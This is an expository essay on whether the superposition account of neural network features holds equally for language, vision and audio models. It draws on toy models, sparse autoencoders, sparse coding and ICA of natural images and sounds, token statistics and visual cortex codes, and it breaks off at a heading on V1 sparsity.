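# Whether the superposition picture of neural network features holds equally for language, vision and audio

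## What the superposition picture claims and how it is tested

The superposition picture is an account of how neural networks store information. A network converts each piece of its input (a fragment of a word, a patch of an image, a short frame of sound) into a list of numbers, which a series of layers then transforms. According to the picture, the list at a given layer represents many more properties of the input than it has entries. The properties share entries, but this causes little interference because any one input has only a few of the properties.

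The superposition picture comes from mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies the computations inside trained networks. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gave it its standard form using very small networks and artificial data, and most of the later evidence comes from language models. The paper also drew on vision to justify its assumption that features are rare. It noted that most positions in an image contain no horizontal edge, curve or dog's head, and it cited older work on the sparse coding of natural images. Researchers now apply tools based on the superposition picture to networks for images, speech and music. If the picture fits those networks badly, the tools will still produce results, but the results may be misleading.

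An activation, written $h$, is the list of numbers that a layer produces for one token, image patch or audio frame. Its length $m$ is the number of dimensions of the layer, and each entry is a neuron. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "written in French" or "curve at 40 degrees". Some neurons stand for a single feature. Others are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in the image classifier Inception v1 that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, and a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

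If single neurons are the wrong unit, directions may be the right one. The linear representation hypothesis says that an activation is approximately a sum of feature directions, each scaled by its feature's value:

$$h \approx \sum_i f_i w_i$$

Here $f_i$ is the value of feature $i$ on this input (zero if the feature is absent) and $w_i$ is a vector that stays the same for every input. The activation has to be linear in the feature values, but the features can be very complicated functions of the input. Elhage and colleagues argue that this format is natural for a network because a neuron in the next layer computes a weighted sum of its inputs, so it can pick up in a single step a feature that lies along a direction.

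Feature $i$ can be read back by taking the dot product of $h$ with $w_i$. If each direction has length 1, the result is $f_i$ plus a sum of terms $f_j (w_i \cdot w_j)$, one for every other active feature. This sum is the interference. It is zero if all the directions are at right angles to each other, but a space of $m$ dimensions holds at most $m$ such directions, so a layer with more features than dimensions must have some interference.

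### Two features in one dimension

In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) describe the smallest case. They take two independent features, each equal to 1 with probability $p$ and to 0 otherwise, and store both in a single number, $h = f_1 - f_2$. The features' directions are $+1$ and $-1$, so they overlap as much as two directions can. The researchers read the features back with the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ estimates $f_1$, and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$ estimates $f_2$.

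| $f_1$ | $f_2$ | $h$ | estimate of $f_1$ | estimate of $f_2$ | probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $(1-p)^2$ |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | $p(1-p)$ |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | $p(1-p)$ |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $p^2$ |

The ReLU readout is wrong only in the last row, where both features are active and cancel. There $h$ is the same as when neither is active, so no decoder can tell the two cases apart. This happens with probability $p^2$, which is one in ten thousand if each feature is active one time in a hundred. Each feature has variance $p(1-p)$, so the share of its variance that the readout explains is $1 - p/(1-p)$, or about 99% at $p = 0.01$ and 57% at $p = 0.3$.

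A linear readout does much worse, however rare the features are. Each feature contributes half of the variance of $h$, which is $2p(1-p)$, and a linear function of $h$ cannot keep one half and discard the other. The best linear estimate of $f_1$ is $p + h/2$, which gives $p - 0.5$ when only the second feature is active, although the true value of $f_1$ is then zero. The squared correlation between $f_1$ and $h$ is exactly one half for every $p$, so a linear decoder explains at most half of each feature's variance. This limit matters for real networks because researchers often look for a feature by training a linear classifier, called a probe, on the activations. Shi and colleagues point out that a low probe score need not mean that the feature is absent.

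Sharing the single dimension between $f_1$ and $f_2$ gives a squared error of $2p^2$. Giving the dimension to $f_1$ alone and always guessing the average for $f_2$ gives a squared error of $p(1-p)$. Sharing therefore gives a lower error whenever $p$ is below one third.

### What happens when a network is free to choose

The example was built by hand, and Elhage and colleagues asked whether training would produce such arrangements on its own. Their toy network takes a list $x$ of feature values, each of them zero with probability $S$ and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. It compresses the list into fewer dimensions with a matrix, $h = Wx$, and then approximates the original list as $\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$. The columns of $W$ are the feature directions. Training minimises the squared error, weighted so that some features count more than others.

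With five features and two dimensions, how many features the network kept depended on how rare they were. When every feature was always present, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When features were absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions, each like the pair in the example above. At 90%, it kept all five, spread out like the corners of a pentagon. A version of the network without the ReLU kept only as many features as it had dimensions, no matter how rare the features were.

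The loss explains this, because when only feature $i$ is active, with value 1, the error it causes at the output for an absent feature $j$ is proportional to $\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot w_j + b_j)^2$. If the two directions point away from each other, the dot product is negative and the error is zero, so an opposite pair adds no error as long as only one feature is active at a time. A slightly negative $b_j$ also removes the error from small positive dot products. Substantial error requires several features to be active at once, which becomes rare as $S$ rises. In a larger experiment, with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the network used half a dimension per stored feature over a wide range of sparsity.

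Network width matters as well as sparsity. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) reports that narrow trained networks give some features a direction of almost zero length, even when the features are all alike, whereas wide networks give every feature a direction of appreciable length. The toy data are also simpler than real data in at least one respect, because their features are mostly independent. Real features tend to occur together, and interference between them can then even help. Elhage and colleagues themselves called it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

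### How much room there is

Two dimensions can hold five feature directions arranged as a pentagon, but real layers have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, which leave room for far more directions with little overlap. The typical overlap can be calculated for one fixed and one random vector in $m$ dimensions, both of length 1. The squares of the random vector's coordinates add up to 1, so by symmetry each averages $1/m$. The cosine between the two vectors is the random vector's coordinate along the fixed direction, so it averages zero with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{m}$. This standard deviation is about 0.036 for $m = 768$, the width of the language model GPT-2 small and of many image and speech networks of similar size. A standard bound on these cosines implies that one could draw some 30 million random directions in 768 dimensions before expecting a single pair with a cosine above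 0.3 or below -0.3.

However, a layer with room for many feature directions may not have room for many features to be active at once. If $k$ features with value 1 are active along random directions in $m$ dimensions, their interference on an absent feature has a typical size of $\sqrt{k/m}$. In 768 dimensions that is 0.16 for 20 active features and 0.51 for 200, so with 200 active, absent features will often look half present. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) makes the same distinction formally, between representing a feature and making it accessible to a linear readout, and shows that a layer can do both for exponentially many features if only a few are active on any input. According to Shi and colleagues, a single linear readout that works for every combination of active features needs a width that grows almost with the square of the number active. Decoders that search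 for the sparsest explanation of each activation need a width roughly proportional to that number.

This arithmetic does not depend on the kind of data. The superposition picture can therefore hold differently for language, vision and audio only if their features differ in number, in how often they are active, or in whether they are directions at all.

### Polysemantic neurons are weak evidence

Polysemantic neurons are a poor sign of superposition, though papers often treat them as the visible one, because they can occur without it. If two features have a neuron each and the code is rotated by 45 degrees, the neurons hold $(f_1 - f_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(f_1 + f_2)/\sqrt{2}$. Both neurons now respond to both features, but the two feature directions are still orthogonal, so the features don't interfere and rotating back recovers both values exactly.

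For this reason, *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) defines superposition in terms of feature directions rather than neurons. The definition requires that each feature's direction overlap with that of at least one other feature in the set, and that some decoder recover every feature's value to within a stated tolerance. The rotated code fails the first condition, so it does not count as superposition.

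Neurons can also become polysemantic without superposition in ways that don't involve rotation. Shi and colleagues describe simplified networks with at least as many neurons as features in which random starting weights happen to push several features towards the same neuron, and training leaves them there. Bricken and colleagues give an example that depends on the training objective, with one on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features that each predict a different next word. The prediction loss is about 0.8 if the neuron fires for one feature and about 0.7 if it fires for two, so training favours the polysemantic neuron. This holds for the cross-entropy loss used to train language models, but under squared error the two options may tie. Two networks could therefore differ in how polysemantic their neurons are because of their objectives rather than their data.

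When a layer applies a function such as ReLU to each entry separately, the neuron axes are special, and it makes sense to ask what one neuron stands for. In a transformer's residual stream, the running total that successive layers read from and add to, no operation singles out the axes, so a mixed response along one of them is very weak evidence of superposition.

### Sparse autoencoders

In the toy model the feature directions are known. In a trained network they have to be estimated, and the usual instrument is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE: a small second network that reconstructs activations from a few active units of a wide hidden layer. Those units are its latents. Bricken and colleagues used a ReLU and a penalty on the total size of the latents, known as an L1 penalty:

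$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

$$\text{loss} = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The second equation is the linear representation hypothesis over again. Each latent value in $z$ is a guess at some $f_i$, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a guess at $w_i$. The number $\lambda$ sets the exchange rate between accuracy and sparsity. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, replaced the penalty with a rule that keeps the $k$ largest latents and sets the rest to zero:

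$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b_{\text{pre}})), \qquad \text{loss} = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert_2^2$$

The L1 penalty also shrinks every latent towards zero, because it penalizes the size of an activation as well as its presence. TopK avoids this and lets the researcher set L0, the number of latents active on one token, patch or frame, directly instead of tuning $\lambda$ to reach it.

Bricken and colleagues used a simple encoder in their sparse autoencoder (SAE), although stronger methods exist for finding sparse codes. They worried that a stronger method might recover features that the network itself cannot access. An SAE is about as powerful as a layer of the network it is used to study.

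Language-model results are the baseline for every comparison with vision and audio. Bricken and colleagues decomposed a 512-neuron layer of a one-layer transformer into 4,096 latents. Replacing the layer's real activations with the SAE's reconstruction kept 79% of the layer's contribution to prediction. A blinded annotator (one of the paper's authors) scored how well each unit could be explained, on a scale where anything above 8 seemed quite interpretable. The median neuron scored 0 and the median sample from the latents scored 12. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, then trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE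 with 16 million latents on GPT-4, but when they ran the model on the reconstructed activations, its predictions fell to the level of a model trained with a tenth of the compute. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, used probes restricted to a handful of neurons instead of SAEs, on seven language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Early layers represented many features, such as particular compound words, through combinations of polysemantic neurons, whereas middle layers had seemingly dedicated neurons for broader contexts such as "this is Python code". So the amount of superposition seems to vary by layer even within one language model.

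### Five claims that come apart

"Superposition" in practice bundles together several claims, and a network can satisfy some of them without the others:

1. Few features are active at once.
2. There are more features than dimensions.
3. Each feature is one direction.
4. The directions are nearly orthogonal.
5. The features that researchers find are ones the network uses.

A layer with 768 dimensions and 50 rare features, each on its own axis, is sparse and linear but has no superposition. A layer could also hold thousands of features that each need a plane or a curve instead of a single direction.

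The L0 that every SAE paper reports is not enough to test sparsity, because the researcher chooses it, either directly with TopK or through $\lambda$ with the L1 penalty. An L0 of 50 is evidence about the network only together with the reconstruction quality at 50 and how quickly that quality improves at higher L0.

Published opinion divides most plainly over the number of features. *Representational Capacity* (2026) treats the millions of latents from Claude 3 Sonnet as direct evidence of superposition, because so many directions cannot all be at right angles in so few dimensions. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, hold that superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis, and that dictionary methods can return interpretable features even where there is no superposition. The evidence seems to me to favour this more cautious view. Researchers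 choose the size of a dictionary, and about 65% of the latents in the largest one for Claude 3 Sonnet never fired on a sample of ten million tokens. A wide dictionary can also split one feature into many. In one of the dictionaries that Bricken and colleagues trained, over a hundred latents responded mainly to the word "the" in different contexts, and the SAE provides no way to tell whether these are one feature or a hundred.

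Barez and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, in which every concept is a single direction, from a weak one, in which some concepts are. Results from probes, steering (changing activations along a chosen direction to change the output) and SAEs support the weak version. Known counterexamples to the strong version include features that trace out curved sets called feature manifolds.

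Near-orthogonality is the easiest of the five to pass by chance. Random directions in 768 dimensions are already nearly orthogonal, so small cosines between latents are almost uninformative. Departures from the random pattern, such as the clustering of related features seen in language models, are more informative.

Testing whether the network uses a feature requires an intervention, because an SAE is trained only on activations, not on what later layers do with them. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens on which the latent fired. Setting the latent to zero made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters. They also trained an SAE on a copy of the model with randomly shuffled weights. Many of its latents responded to single words, but the researchers could interpret hardly any of the others. Controls of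 this kind deserve more weight than descriptions of what a latent responds to. Shi and colleagues cite a test in which SAEs whose directions had barely changed from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several common measures.

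## Sparse structure in natural images, sounds and text

The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues stored more features than they had dimensions only when the features were rare, and the researchers chose how rare to make them. They can't choose this for natural photographs, recordings and books, so finding out whether these consist of rare parts requires studying the data. Vision scientists were working on this question decades before the first sparse autoencoder.

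They started from the efficient coding hypothesis, the idea that sensory systems are adapted to represent natural signals with little redundancy. A signal is redundant to the extent that some parts of it predict others, as one patch of blue sky predicts the next. Horace Barlow, who proposed the hypothesis around 1960, thought that the visual system describes a scene through "a sparse selection of reliable and nonredundant (i.e., independent) elements". Sparseness and independence are separate requirements, and much of the later dispute is about independence.

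### Power spectra and filter responses

Field (1987), in *Relations between the statistics of natural images and the response properties*, tested Barlow's idea on six photographs of outdoor scenes in England and Greece. He first measured how the variation in brightness divides among spatial frequencies, from broad gradients (low frequencies) to fine texture (high ones). Power fell roughly as $1/f^2$. A ring of radius $f$ in the two-dimensional frequency plane has circumference $2\pi f$, so the energy between any frequency $f_0$ and its double is

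$$\int_{f_0}^{2f_0} \frac{k}{f^2}\, 2\pi f \, df = 2\pi k \ln 2$$

which does not depend on $f_0$. Every octave, or doubling of frequency, holds about the same energy, and a scene keeps roughly the same statistics as the viewer walks towards it.

This regularity in the power spectrum is not evidence of sparse causes. Randomly shifting the phase of every frequency in a photograph produces cloudy noise with the same power spectrum but no edges or objects.

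Field also passed the photographs through a bank of filters, each tuned to one place, one orientation and one band of frequencies, much like the simple cells of the primary visual cortex. He calculated how much of the total response variance came from the most active few percent of the filters. Their share was generally largest when each filter covered a band of 0.5 to 1.5 octaves, about the range of cortical cells. With filters like these, most responses to a given image are weak and a few are strong, so the distribution of responses has heavy tails.

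Field also analysed two artificial images. One had dots scattered over 1% of its pixels, and almost all of its Fourier coefficients were nonzero. The other was a sum of ten sine-wave gratings, which takes only 10 of 65,536 Fourier coefficients to describe but a large proportion of the pixels. Whether an image is sparse therefore depends on the elements used to describe it. Local oriented elements give a fairly sparse description of photographs.

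Field warned that six photographs are an "extremely small sample", but later studies of other scenes have also found exponents near 2. Because his code had only as many filters as the image had pixels, it can show how rarely features are active, but not whether they outnumber the dimensions.

### Learning the elements from image patches

Field chose his filters by hand. In 1996 Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, used an algorithm to find them. They modelled an image patch as a sum:

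$$I(x,y) = \sum_i a_i\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

Each element $\phi_i$ is a small picture that stays the same for every patch, and the coefficient $a_i$ is the amount of it in this patch. This is the equation of the linear representation hypothesis with pixels in place of activations. The algorithm minimises

$$E = \sum_{x,y}\Big[I(x,y) - \sum_i a_i\,\phi_i(x,y)\Big]^2 + \lambda \sum_i S(a_i/\sigma)$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity cost, which is lower when a few coefficients are large than when many are moderate, given the same total variance. Olshausen and Field tried three forms of $S$, including the absolute value, which is the L1 penalty that Bricken and colleagues later used in their sparse autoencoder.

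Training alternates between two steps:

1. Inference: with the elements fixed, take a patch and adjust its coefficients until $E$ stops falling. Overlapping elements compete here, because once one of them accounts for an edge, activity in its neighbours adds more to the sparsity cost than it takes off the error.
2. Learning: with the coefficients fixed, move each $\phi_i$ slightly in the direction of $a_i(I - \hat{I})$, averaged over many patches, where $\hat{I}$ is the reconstruction. Each element thereby absorbs some of what the dictionary fails to explain on the patches where that element is active.

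The researchers also repeatedly rescaled the elements to keep the variance of the coefficients constant. Otherwise, larger elements with smaller coefficients would lower the sparsity penalty without making the reconstruction worse.

The 16-by-16-pixel patches came from ten photographs of the American northwest. Olshausen and Field filtered the photographs to flatten their spectrum, so that low frequencies would not dominate the squared error. The 192 elements began as random patterns, and after training on about 400,000 patches, nearly all the elements had become short oriented bars and edges, each confined to one part of the patch and one band of frequencies. Their average bandwidth was 1.1 octaves, compared with about 1.5 for simple cells.

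Principal components analysis, which finds the orthogonal directions of greatest variance, does not produce local edges. Its components spread over the whole patch, and Olshausen and Field got components that looked the same from noise with the same power spectrum as the photographs. The local edges that sparse coding finds must therefore come from structure that the power spectrum does not capture. They are also not an artifact of the sparse coding algorithm, because it recovered the original elements from artificial images made of sparse pixels, sparse gratings or sparse overlapping wavelets.

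Olshausen and Field measured sparsity by kurtosis, which is zero for a bell curve and grows as the tails get heavier. It was 20 for the learned elements and 7 for random ones, so the sparsity penalty makes even a random dictionary look somewhat sparse. These values can be roughly converted to activity rates by assuming that a coefficient is zero except on a fraction $p$ of patches, where it follows a bell curve. Its kurtosis is then $3/p - 3$, so a kurtosis of 20 corresponds to an element active on 13% of patches and a kurtosis of 7 to one active on 30%. In the toy networks, activity rates of 10% to 20% were low enough for four or five features to share two dimensions.

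A dictionary of 192 elements for 256 pixels has fewer elements than dimensions, whereas superposition requires more features than dimensions. The algorithm also allows overcomplete dictionaries, which have more elements than dimensions, and *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997), by the same two researchers, explored them as a possible strategy of the visual cortex. But the researcher chooses the number of elements, as with the width of an SAE.

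An SAE has much the same objective but replaces the inference step with a single pass through an encoder, which allows less competition between latents. *Selectivity and robustness of sparse coding networks* (2020) compares a linear network, a sparse autoencoder with sigmoid units and a sparse coding network with competition, all trained on the same million image patches. All three learned oriented filters, but the units of the sparse coding network responded more selectively to oriented gratings.

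### Independent components and independent subspaces

Independent component analysis (ICA) is a simpler relative of sparse coding that uses as many filters as the input has dimensions. It computes the outputs as $s = Wx$, where $x$ is the patch. Training chooses $W$ to make the outputs as independent as possible by minimising their multi-information, which is the sum of their separate entropies minus their joint entropy and is zero when they are fully independent. Bell and Sejnowski applied ICA to natural scenes in 1997 and again got edge filters. ICA can find sparse directions, but it cannot find superposition, because $W$ is square and invertible and so there is no interference to resolve.

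Independent subspace analysis, which Hyvärinen and Hoyer introduced for images in 2000, has small groups of filters as its units. The groups should be independent of each other, but the filters within a group need not be. The activity of a group is the length of its vector of responses, which for a pair is

$$\sqrt{(w_1 \cdot x)^2 + (w_2 \cdot x)^2}$$

Suppose two filters share a position, orientation and frequency but differ in phase by a quarter of a cycle. As a grating moves past, their responses vary like a sine and a cosine, so the length of the vector they form stays constant. According to *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026), independent subspace analysis recovered this invariance to phase from natural images. This invariance is the defining property of the cortex's complex cells. *Ideal Binocular Disparity Detectors Learned Using Independent Subspace Analysis*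 extends the method to pairs of images from two viewpoints.

Field had built such pairs by hand in 1987, with the length of the response vector representing contrast and its angle representing phase. So even in raw pixels, "an edge here, at this orientation" may correspond to a plane rather than a line, with the position in the plane carrying further information. That is a problem for the claim that each feature is one direction, even before any network is involved.

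### Sounds

The same methods apply to sound recordings, which are sequences of pressure values rather than grids of brightness values. *Temporal Low-Order Statistics of Natural Sounds*, a 1996 paper by Attias and Schreiner, covers cat vocalizations, birdsong, wolf cries, environmental sounds, speech and three kinds of music. In all of them, the distribution of amplitudes within each frequency band had an exponential tail. This parallels the heavy-tailed filter responses that Field found in images.

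Lewicki (2002), in *Efficient coding of natural sounds*, applied ICA to short stretches of waveform and found that the filters depended on the class of sound. Animal vocalizations gave long filters, each covering a narrow band of frequencies, like the sinusoids of a Fourier transform. Environmental sounds gave brief filters whose bandwidth grew with frequency, like wavelets. The filters showed the relation between frequency and bandwidth found in the nerve fibres of the cochlea, which turns sound into nerve signals, only when he combined the classes. Because the researcher chooses the mixture, there is some freedom to match the biology.

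Speech alone also gave filters that match those of the auditory nerve well, and Lewicki suggested that speech makes efficient use of the way the ear encodes sound. He had tested only American English, but Stilp and Assgari (2015) repeated the analysis on languages from around the world and also found general agreement with the nerve data.

Cutting sound into blocks has a drawback, because a block boundary can fall in the middle of a click. Smith and Lewicki, in *Learning efficient auditory codes using spikes predicts cochlear filters*, allowed each element, or kernel, to start at any moment:

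$$x(t) = \sum_m \sum_i s_i^m\, \phi_m(t - \tau_i^m) + \epsilon(t)$$

Here $\tau_i^m$ and $s_i^m$ are the time and size of the $i$-th occurrence of kernel $m$. Smith and Lewicki found them with matching pursuit, a greedy method. It picks the kernel and time that best match the signal, subtracts that contribution, and repeats on the remainder until the best match falls below a threshold. The result is approximate because finding the sparsest description exactly is NP-hard (Strahl and Mertins, 2008).

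Smith and Lewicki trained 30 kernels on spoken sentences. The kernels started as random noise and became brief tones with a sharp attack and a gradual decay. Twenty-five of them had a correlation above 0.8 with a filter measured in the auditory nerve of a cat, and the other five had correlations above 0.5. The researchers chose the closest recorded filter for each kernel and aligned the two by hand, which inflates the correlations somewhat, but the lopsided shape appeared without any tuning towards it. In 2006 they reported similar kernels for natural sounds as well as speech.

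The learned code's efficiency depended on how much detail it had to keep. At 10 to 20 kilobits per second, its fidelity was about twice that of Fourier or wavelet codes, but above 60 kilobits per second those codes were much better. A few discrete events can thus capture the main structure of speech, but encoding the last details this way takes many bits. Kernels trained on music were longer than those trained on speech, so even within audio there may be no single set of sparse elements.

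### Text

Text looks sparse even without a learned dictionary. A language model receives it as tokens, with exactly one token from the vocabulary at each position. Most tokens in the vocabulary are also rare. Under Zipf's law, a word's frequency is inversely proportional to its frequency rank. In a vocabulary of 50,000 items that followed the law exactly, the most common item would make up 8.8% of the text, and the thousandth would be about one word in 11,400. About 98% of the vocabulary would each occur less than once in ten thousand words.

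*A path to natural language through tokenisation and transformers* (Berman and Stapleton, 2026) explains that real text departs from Zipf's law at both ends. The few most common words occur more often than the law predicts, and many of the rarest occur only once in a given collection. The tokenizer also affects how token frequencies are distributed. Byte-pair encoding, a common tokenization method, starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token. Berman and Stapleton found that more merging moves token frequencies closer to Zipf's law.

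Zipf's law is no stronger evidence of meaningful causes than the $1/f^2$ spectrum, because random typing also produces a power law in word frequency. If $V$ letters and a space are all equally likely, the exponent is $\ln(V+1)/\ln V$, or about 1.01 for 26 letters.

It also concerns words, whereas the features of a language model include properties such as "written in French", which can hold for thousands of tokens in a row, and "noun", which is true of a large part of any text. Word frequencies tell us little about how often such features are active. They do tell us that a language model has to handle tens of thousands of items that are almost always absent. Two tokens also never share a position. In the earlier example of two features in one dimension, the ReLU readout failed only when both were active, and for tokens at the input that case never arises. (Such exclusions are one form of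 the correlations that can change how a network arranges its features.)

Text may only appear sparser than images or sound because people have already divided language into words before the tokenizer processes it, whereas a vision model receives a photograph that nobody has divided into parts.

### Adding, covering and lining up

All the dictionaries above build a signal by addition. Sounds combine the same way, so the waveform of two people talking at once is the sum of their separate waveforms. But many audio networks receive a spectrogram on a logarithmic scale, where the values for separate sounds do not add. In a given frequency band, adding a second, unrelated sound of equal power raises the level by 3 decibels, but adding one 20 decibels weaker raises it by only 0.04, so the louder sound practically hides the quieter one.

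In images, near objects normally occlude far ones, so their brightnesses do not add. Suppose a white bar of brightness 1 passes behind a grey square of brightness 0.5, on a black background. Adding the two gives 1.5 where they overlap, but the camera records 0.5. An additive model therefore needs another element with value −1 in the shape of the overlap, which depends on both objects. Every overlap makes the representation less sparse, because it requires extra elements that belong to neither object. Shading is easier to model additively, because light multiplies a surface's reflectance and taking logarithms turns that product into a sum.

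An additive dictionary represents the boundary between two surfaces in a small image patch as an edge. This works well, but it means the causes Olshausen and Field recovered are edges rather than objects.

Each word in a text has its own position, so words don't add together as sounds do or cover each other as objects in an image can. Any overlap between their representations arises later, when the network moves information from one position to another. The meanings of words often don't add either. For example, the meaning of "hot dog" is not the sum of the meanings of "hot" and "dog".

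A network could still represent its input additively. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) point out that adding a picture of an elephant to a picture of a pink ball gives a blurry mixture, not a picture of both. They then added an image network's activations for the two pictures and compared the sum with the network's activations for a single picture containing both objects. Over ten such examples, the sum was significantly more similar to the activations for the combined picture than the activations for the two separate pictures were to each other. Adding pixels instead of activations gave no such advantage.

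That baseline is easy to beat, however, because averaging two vectors partly cancels what is unique to each. Suppose the three activation vectors share only one component, equal in length to the part unique to each vector. The two separate pictures then have a cosine similarity of 0.50, while their average has a similarity of 0.58 to the combined picture, even if the objects' representations are not additive. The experiment makes approximate additivity plausible, but with ten examples and this baseline it does not establish much more.

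### How much oriented filters gain

*Natural Image Coding in V1* (Eichhorn, Sinz and Bethge, 2009) found that edge filters improve the description of images very little, even though they emerge so reliably that they look like the natural parts of images. The baseline was random whitening, which removes every correlation between pairs of pixels and then rotates the result at random, so the filters have no regular shape. ICA, which produces the edge filters, differs only in choosing the rotation that makes the outputs most independent.

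On 7 by 7 pixel patches from colour photographs, random whitening removed 4.07 bits of redundancy per dimension. ICA removed another 0.13 bits, or 3.2% of the total. The gain from ICA was 2.4% on grey versions of the same patches, and larger patches made little difference.

Eichhorn and colleagues also fitted a model that has no preferred filters. It gives each whitened patch a probability that depends only on the length of its vector, which is roughly its contrast. This model fitted better than ICA, although it has only two parameters and the ICA rotation has over ten thousand for colour patches. It improved on the random baseline by 0.28 bits per dimension for colour patches and 0.29 for grey ones, compared with 0.16 and 0.09 for ICA.

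This happens because patches differ in contrast. Many filters respond strongly to a busy patch and hardly any to a patch of sky, so the outputs of ICA rise and fall together. To check this, Eichhorn and colleagues shuffled each output separately across patches, which preserves its distribution but removes its dependence on the others. Random filters applied to the shuffled data gave outputs that followed a bell curve almost exactly, unlike their outputs on the real data.

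This weakens the argument from heavy tails. Random filters on whitened patches also have heavy-tailed responses, and the responses of ICA filters have only moderately heavier tails. A heavy-tailed direction may therefore only reflect that some inputs are stronger overall than others. Network activations could have heavy tails for the same reason if their lengths vary, so researchers should compare any direction proposed as a feature with random directions.

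Earlier studies had reported larger gains. Lewicki and Olshausen found 15% to 20%, but they had already passed their images through a filter that removes much of the pairwise redundancy, which makes the remaining gain look bigger. Lee and colleagues found over 100% for colour images, but Eichhorn and colleagues could not reproduce this gain using the same data.

A more convincing reply is that ICA is too weak a model to settle the question. Chandler and Field estimated that images contain more higher-order structure than pairwise structure, though such estimates are difficult in many dimensions. Eichhorn and colleagues agree that the higher-order structure exists and that linear filters capture little of it. In their preliminary tests, oriented filters combined with divisive normalization, which scales responses down when overall activity is high, gave an improvement of about 10%. Normalization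 alone was only 2% worse. They did not test the overcomplete, noisy model that Olshausen and Field had proposed, but they expected it to fit at least about as well as the contrast model.

Bits are also a poor measure of superposition. Most of the redundancy in a photograph is the similar brightness of neighbouring pixels, which any whitening removes. A feature that is present in one patch in a hundred adds at most 0.08 bits per patch to the description, however much it matters to a viewer. The small gain is therefore compatible with rare causes, though the measurements do rule out that images are sums of independent rare causes.

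### From causes in the data to features in a network

Even if images have sparse causes, a network trained on them may not represent those causes. Klindt and colleagues show that a classifier's activations are a linear function of the causes if the classifier reaches the optimum of its training objective, every cause matters for the task, and the activations determine the causes. Sparse coding can then recover the causes when few enough are active. These conditions are strong. For example, a network can tell dogs from cats without representing the direction of the light. And when there are more causes than dimensions, the linear map can be inverted only because the causes are sparse, so the argument assumes the sparsity we want to test.

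The amount of input behind each activation also matters. By the rough conversion above, about 25 of Olshausen and Field's 192 elements are active on a patch. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for image networks, contains 196 such patches and therefore about 4,900 active elements. A single vector of 768 numbers summarising the whole image cannot hold them all, because along random directions their interference would be about two and a half times as large as a feature itself. The network has to discard most of these elements or replace them with fewer, more abstract features, and which features it keeps depends on its training objective as well as on the image.

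## What recordings from visual cortex show

Decades of recordings from animal visual cortex mostly measure sparsity, which is not enough to support the superposition picture for vision. A sparse code and a code in superposition use very different numbers of units for the same features. Interpretability researchers sometimes still treat work on visual cortex as an early discovery of superposition. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), for example, describes superposition in visual data, "under a different name", as a founding observation of computational neuroscience, and cites the sparse coding work of Olshausen and Field.

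### Expanded and compressed codes

A classical sparse code has a separate unit for every feature, so it needs many units, most of them inactive at any moment. Superposition represents more features than there are units. The two are easy to confuse because both rely on features being rare.

Suppose that images contain 1,000 independent features, each active on 1% of images, with values that follow a bell curve when active. About ten are then active at a time. An expanded code uses 1,000 neurons, one per feature, while a compressed code needs fewer. Compressed sensing is the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. It requires the number of neurons to exceed some multiple of $K \log(N/K)$ when $K$ of $N$ features are active, a condition that Klindt and colleagues apply to superposition. Here $K \log(N/K)$ is 46, so 200 neurons might be enough. The features are equally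 rare in every row below, but the neurons differ in how active they are.

| Code | Neurons | Features per neuron | Images on which a neuron is active | Kurtosis of its responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron per feature | 1,000 | 1 | 1% | 297 |
| Each feature on 4 neurons | 200 | 20 | 18% | 15 |
| Each feature on all neurons | 200 | 1,000 | over 99.9% | 0.3 |

The last column assumes that a neuron gives equal weight to all its features, so the kurtosis of their sum is that of one feature divided by the number of features. A fully mixed neuron is almost never silent, and its responses nearly follow a bell curve. Quiet neurons are therefore evidence that features are rare and that mixing is not heavy. Light mixing is harder to rule out, because a neuron that carries 20 rare features responds much like a neuron dedicated to one fairly common feature.

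The human optic nerve has about a million fibres and the primary visual cortex (V1) has well over a hundred million neurons, so V1 has enough neurons for an expanded code. This doesn't prove that V1 has a neuron for every feature, because nobody knows how many features it represents.

### How sparse V1 activity is

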